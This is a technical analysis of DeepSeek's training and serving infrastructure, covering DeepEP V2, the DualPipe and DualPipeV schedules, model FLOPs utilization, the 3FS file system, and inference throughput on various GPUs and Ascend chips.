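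DeepSeek's 2026 rewrite, DeepEP V2, uses 4 to 6 SMs instead of 24 for training like V3's and, according to its documentation, is at least as fast. The tests used 6 SMs on four nodes and 12 on two. Going from 24 to 6 frees 14% of the chip for computation. Dispatch ran at 61 GB/s on four nodes and 90 GB/s on two. Excluding data that stays within a node, the rates are about 46 and 45 GB/s, again roughly 90% of the network card's limit.

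DeepSeek says V2's peak performance is up to 1.3 times V1's, but 90 GB/s is more than twice V1's published rate for two nodes. The two sets of tests probably used different hardware, and V2's batches were twice as large. DeepSeek identifies the chips in the V2 tests only as Hopper, a generation that includes the H100 with its faster NVLink. V2 needs more memory for buffers than V1 and no longer supports the low-latency mode that used no SMs.

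Nvidia's competing library, Hybrid-EP, needs about 4 SMs to approach the card's limit on four H100 nodes. On the newer Grace Blackwell system, Nvidia trained DeepSeek-V3 at 943 TFLOPS per GPU with Hybrid-EP and 829 with what was probably the first version of DeepEP. The V1 figures from H800s therefore left room for improvement, mainly by using fewer SMs rather than by speeding up transfers.

### DualPipe, step by step

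DeepEP speeds up transfers between GPUs, and DualPipe schedules computation to run during them. DeepSeek published a schedule and profiles for DualPipe but no speed figure, so the evidence for its benefit comes from formulas and V3's overall training speed.

DeepSeek trained V3 with pipeline parallelism, dividing the model's layers into 16 consecutive stages on different GPUs. The training data passes through the stages in small portions called micro-batches, first forward to make predictions and then backward to work out how to adjust the parameters. The last GPUs are idle until the first micro-batch arrives, and the first GPUs have to wait for it to come back. Engineers call these idle periods bubbles.

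DualPipe works as follows:

1. Each GPU holds two stages, one counted from each end of the model. The first GPU holds stages 1 and 16, the second holds stages 2 and 15, and so on.
2. Micro-batches enter the pipeline at both ends and travel in opposite directions.
3. Once the pipeline is full, each GPU has a forward task from one direction and a backward task from the other.
4. The GPU splits each task into attention, dispatch, expert computation and combine. It alternates between the two tasks, so that one computes while the other's data is on the network.

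In the backward task, a GPU must first calculate how the previous stage's output should change, because that stage needs the result immediately. It can calculate the adjustments to its own stage's weights later, when it would otherwise be idle. DeepSeek manually adjusted how many SMs to give to communication and to computation. According to the technical report, this schedule lets the GPUs completely hide both the expert traffic and the traffic between stages.

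The report compares DualPipe with two other schedules. 1F1B alternates forward and backward tasks, and ZB1P also postpones the weight adjustments to fill bubbles. In the formulas below, P is the number of stages, F is the time for a forward task, B is the time for a full backward task, W is the part of B spent on weights, and F&B is the time for a forward and a backward task that overlap.

| | 1F1B | ZB1P | DualPipe |
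|---|---|---|---|
| Idle time | (P − 1)(F + B) | (P − 1)(F + B − 2W) | (P/2 − 1)(F&B + B − 3W) |
| 16 stages, computation only | 45 | 15 | 14 |
| 16 stages, with equal communication | 90 | 60 | 28 |
| Copies of the parameters | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Stored intermediate results, 16 stages | 16 | 16 | 17 |

The two examples use made-up units of time. With computation only, F is 1, B is 2, W is 1 and F&B is 3. Adding an equal amount of communication doubles F to 2 and B to 4, but F&B stays at 3 because the communication overlaps with the computation. DualPipe has only slightly less idle time than ZB1P in the first example, but less than half as much in the second. In the second example it also needs only 3 units of working time for each forward and backward pair, compared with 6 for a schedule without overlap. That saving grows with the number of micro-batches, while the idle time stays the same.

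In V3's actual training, Zhao and colleagues measured 2.06 seconds of bubbles in a step of 19.9 seconds, or about 10%.

### The case against two copies

Holding two stages on each GPU means storing every parameter twice. DeepSeek considered the extra memory acceptable because V3's experts make up most of the model and are spread over 64 GPUs per stage. With 16 stages, each GPU holds only about 1/1,024 of the expert parameters per copy.

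On the day of the release, Qi, Wan and colleagues (2025) argued in *DualPipe could be better without the Dual* that the second copy was unnecessary. The two halves of DualPipe's pipeline are mirror images, so in an eight-GPU pipeline the first and last GPUs hold the same stages and follow the same schedule. Qi and colleagues removed one half and let each micro-batch travel down the remaining GPUs and back up. To keep the number of GPUs the same, they divided the model into twice as many stages.

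This version stores each parameter once. Its idle time is (P − 1)/2 times the bracketed term in DualPipe's formula, where P is now the number of GPUs. In the two examples, the idle time is 15 and 30 units instead of 14 and 28. This version also doubles the traffic between stages, but that traffic is small compared with the expert traffic. DeepSeek added the method to its repository as DualPipeV, which supports the criticism. The University of Washington's *Introducing Piper* (2026) uses a DualPipeV schedule to show why training software needs fine control over the order of work on each GPU.

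### Utilization in training

Model FLOPs utilization (MFU) is the share of a chip's peak arithmetic that goes into the model's own calculations, so it reflects the combined effect of kernels, transfers and idle time. Zhao and colleagues report that V3 trained on 272.8 billion tokens per day on 2,048 GPUs, or about 1,540 tokens per second per GPU. At roughly 250 billion operations per token, that is 385 TFLOPS per GPU, or 38.9% of the H800's BF16 peak. DeepSeek also gives a higher figure, 432 TFLOPS or 43.7%, which includes attention from each token to later ones, even though the model does not use that attention.

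DeepSeek did most of V3's matrix multiplication in FP8, where the peak is twice as high as in BF16, so measuring V3 against the BF16 peak overstates its utilization. Its 385 TFLOPS is 39% of the BF16 peak and 19% of the FP8 peak. Attention and some other operations stayed in higher precision, so the fairest percentage is between those two.

Meta reported an MFU of 38% to 43% for Llama 3.1 on H100s, according to *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026). That is about 376 to 425 TFLOPS per GPU, so each of DeepSeek's H800s did about as much computation per second as each of Meta's H100s. FP8 gave DeepSeek faster arithmetic, but Llama 3.1's largest model has no separate experts, so Meta avoided the traffic that V3 has to overlap with computation.

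Higher percentages are possible on the H100, at least in smaller runs. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports 558 TFLOPS per GPU, or 56% of the BF16 peak, for a run of about 15,600 GPU-hours. V3's 14.8 trillion training tokens would take about 2.7 million GPU-hours at the measured speed. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports only 21% of the BF16 peak for steady training on Nvidia's newer B300. That chip's peak is 2,250 TFLOPS, so each GPU still delivered about 470 TFLOPS, more than V3 achieved on the H800.

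## 3FS and the online service: storage reads and tokens per second

Training and serving also need storage. During training, GPUs read data from it and save copies of the partly trained model to it. In DeepSeek's online service, they load KV caches saved from earlier requests. DeepSeek uses 3FS, the Fire-Flyer File System, for all of this. 3FS combines the drives of many servers into one shared file system.

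### How 3FS stores and reads a file

An, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC*, describe the design. 3FS cuts each file into chunks and keeps copies of every chunk in a chain, an ordered set of storage areas on different drives. It handles a file as follows:

1. A metadata service picks a starting point in a table of chains and decides how many chains the file will use.
2. 3FS assigns the chunks to those chains in turn. With four chains, the first one gets chunks 1, 5, 9 and so on, so a program reading the file can draw on many drives at once.
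3. A write passes along the chain until every copy has the new data.
4. A read can go to any copy.

Each drive belongs to several chains, which spreads the load evenly. 3FS stores everything twice, so the 44 PB of drives in DeepSeek's 180 storage servers hold only about 22 PB of data. Lockwood, a storage specialist, notes that the design seems to trade capacity for more operations per second. That is probably a good trade for AI training, where programs read data far more often than they change it.

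A client that reads from many servers at once can overload its network card. After fetching the data from its drive, a 3FS server therefore requests permission from the client to send it, and the client limits how many servers send at the same time. An and colleagues acknowledge that this makes each read slower but say high throughput depends on it.

### The 6.6 TiB/s read test

The test in DeepSeek's *Fire-Flyer File System* used 180 storage servers, each with sixteen drives and two 200 Gbit/s network cards. More than 500 client machines, each with one such card, read large blocks of data at a combined rate of about 6.6 TiB/s (7.3 TB/s) while training jobs were also using the network.

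The storage servers' 360 network cards limited throughput. At 25 GB/s each, they could carry 9 TB/s (8.2 TiB/s), and the test used about 81% of that. The clients' cards could have received at least 12.5 TB/s. Each of the 2,880 drives delivered only about 2.5 GB/s over a connection that can carry nearly 8 GB/s.

An and colleagues reported 8 TB/s for this system in 2024, or 89% of the same limit. The 2025 figure is lower, possibly because of the training traffic. Both figures are high for the field. An and colleagues give 5 TB/s as the peak for the all-flash storage of Perlmutter, an American supercomputer.

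The 2025 test also used the same number of storage servers, with the same drives and network cards, as the cluster DeepSeek built in 2021 with 10,000 Nvidia A100 GPUs. Each client had a single 200 Gbit/s network card, like the A100 machines, while DeepSeek's H800 nodes have eight 400 Gbit/s cards. The 6.6 TiB/s figure is therefore good evidence about DeepSeek's storage software but not about the H800.

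In the A100 cluster, storage and GPU traffic share one network. DeepSeek put them in separate lanes and turned off the network cards' standard congestion control because it could not find settings that suited both. DeepSeek saves models to 3FS at more than 10 GiB/s per machine, so it can save every five minutes and lose little work when hardware fails. Lockwood considers this acceptable at 10,000 GPUs but expects it to fail in much larger clusters.

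### Outside tests and the sorting result

*Network Storage and Scaling Characteristics of a Distributed Filesystem*, published by maknee in September 2025, reports independent measurements of 3FS. Maknee, a student, ran 3FS on five servers, each with one fast drive and one 100 Gbit/s network card, and kept three copies of the data. Reads reached 10.3 GB/s, or 82% of the card's 12.5 GB/s, which is very close to DeepSeek's percentage on a far larger system.

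A 1 MB read, however, took 1.09 milliseconds, more than twice the 0.48 predicted from drive and network speeds. maknee suspects the software is responsible, and the permission step may contribute. Writes reached only 1.8 GB/s because every copy has to receive the data. On an older cluster with 25 Gbit/s cards, large blocks reached up to 2.5 GB/s, but 4 KB blocks reached only about 1 GB/s. DeepSeek's large-block test is therefore a poor predictor of throughput for work that reads many small pieces.

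DeepSeek also tested 3FS with GraySort, a benchmark of how fast a system sorts a very large dataset. DeepSeek's data-processing program, Smallpond, sorted 110.5 TiB in 30 minutes and 14 seconds, or 3.66 TiB (4.0 TB) per minute, using 25 storage servers and 50 computing servers. Tencent's 2016 GraySort result was 44.8 TB per minute on 512 servers, about 11 times as fast in total and 1.6 times as fast per server.

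The network was probably not the limit in DeepSeek's run. The program first divides the data into 8,192 ranges and then sorts each range, so it reads everything from 3FS twice. These reads averaged about 134 GB/s, or 11% of what the computing servers' network cards could receive. The sorting figure thus depends heavily on the processors, the writes and the program, so it measures the file system only indirectly.

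### KV caches on disk

Many requests begin with text the model has already processed, such as the earlier turns of a conversation. DeepSeek keeps the KV cache for this text on disk, in a system built on 3FS, and loads it when a new request starts with the same text. An and colleagues write that this reduces serving costs by an order of magnitude.

DeepSeek's *open infra index* (2025) reports that reads of these caches peaked at 40 GiB/s per client machine. Each machine had one 400 Gbit/s card for this traffic, so the peak was 86% of the card's limit. At 70 KB per token, the peak corresponds to about 610,000 tokens per second.

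On the day that DeepSeek described, the disk cache supplied 342 billion input tokens, which works out at an average of about 280 GB/s for the whole service. That is only 4% of the rate in the 6.6 TiB/s test. Reading these tokens from the cache saves a great deal of computation. Loading a token's cache takes 1.4 microseconds on a 400 Gbit/s card, while a node of eight H800s needs about 31 microseconds to process a new input token.

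### A day of the online service

DeepSeek's *Day 6* covers the 24 hours from noon Beijing time on 27 February 2025. All V3 and R1 requests ran on H800s, including those from the free website and app.

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Nodes in use | 226.75 on average, 278 at the peak |
| Input tokens | 608 billion, 56.3% of them from the disk cache |
| Output tokens | 168 billion |
| Input rate | about 73,700 tokens per second per prefill node |
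| Output rate | about 14,800 tokens per second per decode node |
| Speed for each user | 20 to 22 output tokens per second |
| Average context during output | 4,989 tokens |

The two rates apply to different nodes. Dividing the day's 608 billion input tokens by 86,400 seconds and then by 73,700 gives about 95 prefill nodes. The same calculation for output gives 131 decode nodes. The total of 226 or 227 matches the reported average, which confirms how DeepSeek defined the rates, though all the numbers come from its own records.

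The input rate includes tokens read from the cache, which the GPUs did not have to process. Without them, the rate falls to about 32,000 tokens per second per node, or 4,000 per GPU. Not counting attention, V3 performs roughly 74 billion operations per token, two for each of the 37 billion parameters it uses. By that count, the prefill GPUs sustained about 300 TFLOPS, or 15% of the FP8 peak.

DeepSeek also calculated a "cost profit margin" of 545% by comparing the $87,072 cost of renting the GPUs at $2 an hour with the $562,027 it would have earned by charging R1's full price for every token. Actual revenue was much lower because V3 was cheaper, the website and app were free, and there were discounts at night. Advisor Perspectives' *DeepSeek’s ‘Theoretical’ Profit Margins Are Just That* (2025) adds that the costs seem to leave out research and development.

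### Why decode runs on 144 GPUs

DeepSeek arranges its prefill nodes in groups of four and its decode nodes in groups of 18. Each group holds one complete set of experts, plus 32 extra copies of the most heavily used ones, for a total of 288 per layer. Each prefill GPU therefore holds nine of these experts and each decode GPU holds two. Every GPU also has its own copy of the shared expert.

The large decode group lets each expert process more tokens each time a GPU reads that expert's weights. The day's figures imply about 93,000 simultaneous requests, or 88 per decode GPU. With 144 GPUs sending tokens to the same set of experts, each copy of an expert receives about 350 tokens per step on average. It would receive fewer than 80 in a four-node group.

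At 20 to 22 tokens per second, a decode step takes about 48 milliseconds. The table shows the minimum time each resource would need for this step at its nominal peak speed, with 88 requests per GPU.

| Resource | Work in one step | Minimum time |
|---|---|---|
| Network card | sending each token to eight experts and back, in 58 layers | 18 ms |
| Arithmetic | 74 billion operations per token in FP8 and 85 billion for attention in BF16 | 11 ms |
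| Memory | reading 31 GB of KV caches, not counting weights | 9 ms |

The network comes closest to its limit, but it still needs less than 40% of the step. These times can overlap because DeepSeek alternates between two half-batches. Much of the remaining loss probably comes from uneven work. Requests differ in length and some experts are used more than others, and one overloaded GPU holds up the rest of its group. To limit this, DeepSeek runs separate load balancers for prefill, decode and the experts. It also moves nodes to research and training at night, when there are fewer requests.

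### The same models on other hardware

Zuo and colleagues at Huawei compared DeepSeek's live service with three other results, all converted to tokens per second per GPU or Ascend chip. DeepSeek's profile is a recording of its software running on H800s under controlled conditions, with 4,096-token inputs. SGLang is a widely used open-source program for serving models. The figures in brackets are tokens per second per TFLOPS of the chip's peak 8-bit performance.

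| System | Input, without cache hits | Output |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's live service, H800 | 4,026 (2.03) | 1,850 (0.93) |
| DeepSeek's profile, H800 | 7,839 (3.96) | 2,325 (1.17) |
| SGLang, H100 | 6,288 (3.18) | 2,172 (1.10) |
| Huawei's software, Ascend 910 | 5,655 (3.76) | 1,943 (1.29) |

The live service reached 51% of the profile's speed for input and 80% for output. The profile used equal inputs and well-balanced experts, which are much easier to handle than a day of real requests, so it is fairer to compare the profile with the other two tests. DeepSeek's H800s were faster than SGLang's H100s in both phases of those tests, despite the H800's slower links. The difference is mainly due to software, and SGLang's developers were still improving theirs. Zuo and colleagues estimate that SGLang would reach 7,417 input tokens per second if the experts were perfectly balanced.

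Huawei sells the Ascend and has an interest in the comparison. The abstract of its paper emphasizes tokens per TFLOPS, which favors a chip with a lower peak. Even by that measure, Huawei's measured input rate was below that of DeepSeek's profile, and Huawei leads only with a projected 4.45 for perfectly balanced experts. Huawei did measure its lead in output, but it assumed that 70% of the guesses in speculative decoding are right. Decode also depends so much on memory and the network that dividing by peak arithmetic is a weak test of efficiency. It is safer to conclude that an Ascend 910 delivered 72% of the profile's input rate and 84% of its output rate, with a smaller batch.

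LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports higher output from SGLang on 96 H100s, at 22,300 tokens per second per node, or about 2,790 per GPU. The inputs were only 2,000 tokens long, and shorter contexts leave less cache to read and allow larger batches.

The weaker H20 achieved much higher utilization. LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025) reports 16,500 input tokens and 5,700 output tokens per second per node, with inputs of 4,096 tokens. The input rate is half that of DeepSeek's live service, although the H20 has 15% of the H800's peak arithmetic throughput. By the same estimate of 74 billion operations per token, the H20 used about 52% of its FP8 peak in prefill. A slower chip is easier to keep busy, so high utilization does not by itself indicate better software.

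### Measurements on newer chips in 2026

Throughput also depends on how fast each user receives text, because faster responses require smaller batches. Huawei's output fell from 1,943 to 974 tokens per second per chip when it cut the time per token from about 50 to 25 milliseconds, and to 538 at 15 milliseconds. The research firm SemiAnalysis therefore reports throughput at a stated speed per user. MLPerf, an industry benchmark, has an "offline" test without a response-time limit and a "server" test with one.

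The results below are for DeepSeek-R1. Only rows with the same conditions are comparable. SemiAnalysis gives its costs per million total tokens, so its rates appear to count both input and output tokens.

| Chip | Conditions | Tokens per second per GPU |
|---|---|---|
| H200 | 50 tokens/s per user, 8,000 in and 1,000 out | 982 |
| B300 | same | 1,779 |
| H200 | 57 tokens/s per user | 1,302 |
| GB300 NVL72 | same | 8,552 |
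| Hopper generation | MLPerf offline, 2025 | 1,253 |
| GB300 NVL72 | MLPerf offline, 2025 | 5,842 |
| GB300 NVL72, 288 GPUs | MLPerf offline, 2026 | about 8,650 |

The first two rows come from SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* and *Running DeepSeek R1 on B300*, and the next two from a direct comparison by SemiAnalysis. Nvidia published the 2025 MLPerf results, including an unofficial one for Hopper. The Decoder reported the 2026 total of 2.49 million tokens per second.

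GB300 NVL72 is a rack in which NVLink connects 72 GPUs, compared with eight in a DeepSeek node. In SemiAnalysis' comparison, it was 6.6 times as fast per GPU as the H200. Its advantage over the H100 is harder to establish because SemiAnalysis' H100 figures conflict. One comparison lists 739 tokens per second at 45 tokens per second per user, but *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100* lists only 74 tokens per second at 50 tokens per second per user. The small change in user speed cannot explain a tenfold difference.

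By the measure SemiAnalysis appears to use, DeepSeek's live service handled about 2,770 tokens per second per H800, excluding cache hits, compared with 1,388 per H200 at 30 tokens per second per user. The lower figure does not mean the H200 is the slower chip, because DeepSeek's users received only about 21 tokens per second and its requests had far less input per output token.

Software changed the results considerably even on the same hardware. Nvidia reports that GB300 systems became up to 2.7 times as fast on MLPerf's server test of DeepSeek-R1 in six months. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) tracks the larger DeepSeek V4 after its release in April 2026. On Nvidia's B200, throughput per watt rose about 1.7 times in six weeks. On AMD's MI355X, it rose more than a hundredfold in 26 days, but each user had received only one or two tokens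 per second at the start. Early measurements can therefore greatly understate what a chip can do. Newer hardware is also faster. Nvidia's *MLPerf Benchmarks* gives its Vera Rubin NVL72 system up to 3.7 times the throughput of GB300 NVL72 in September 2026.

Comparing two systems from the same chip generation shows the effect of the links between GPUs most clearly. According to SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B*, the 72-GPU GB200 rack produced up to 4.4 times as many tokens per GPU as B200 servers, at 125 tokens per second per user. Both ran the same serving software in a 4-bit format. Shan and colleagues attribute the rack's advantage for V4 to the traffic between experts, which can stay on NVLink within the rack instead of crossing InfiniBand.
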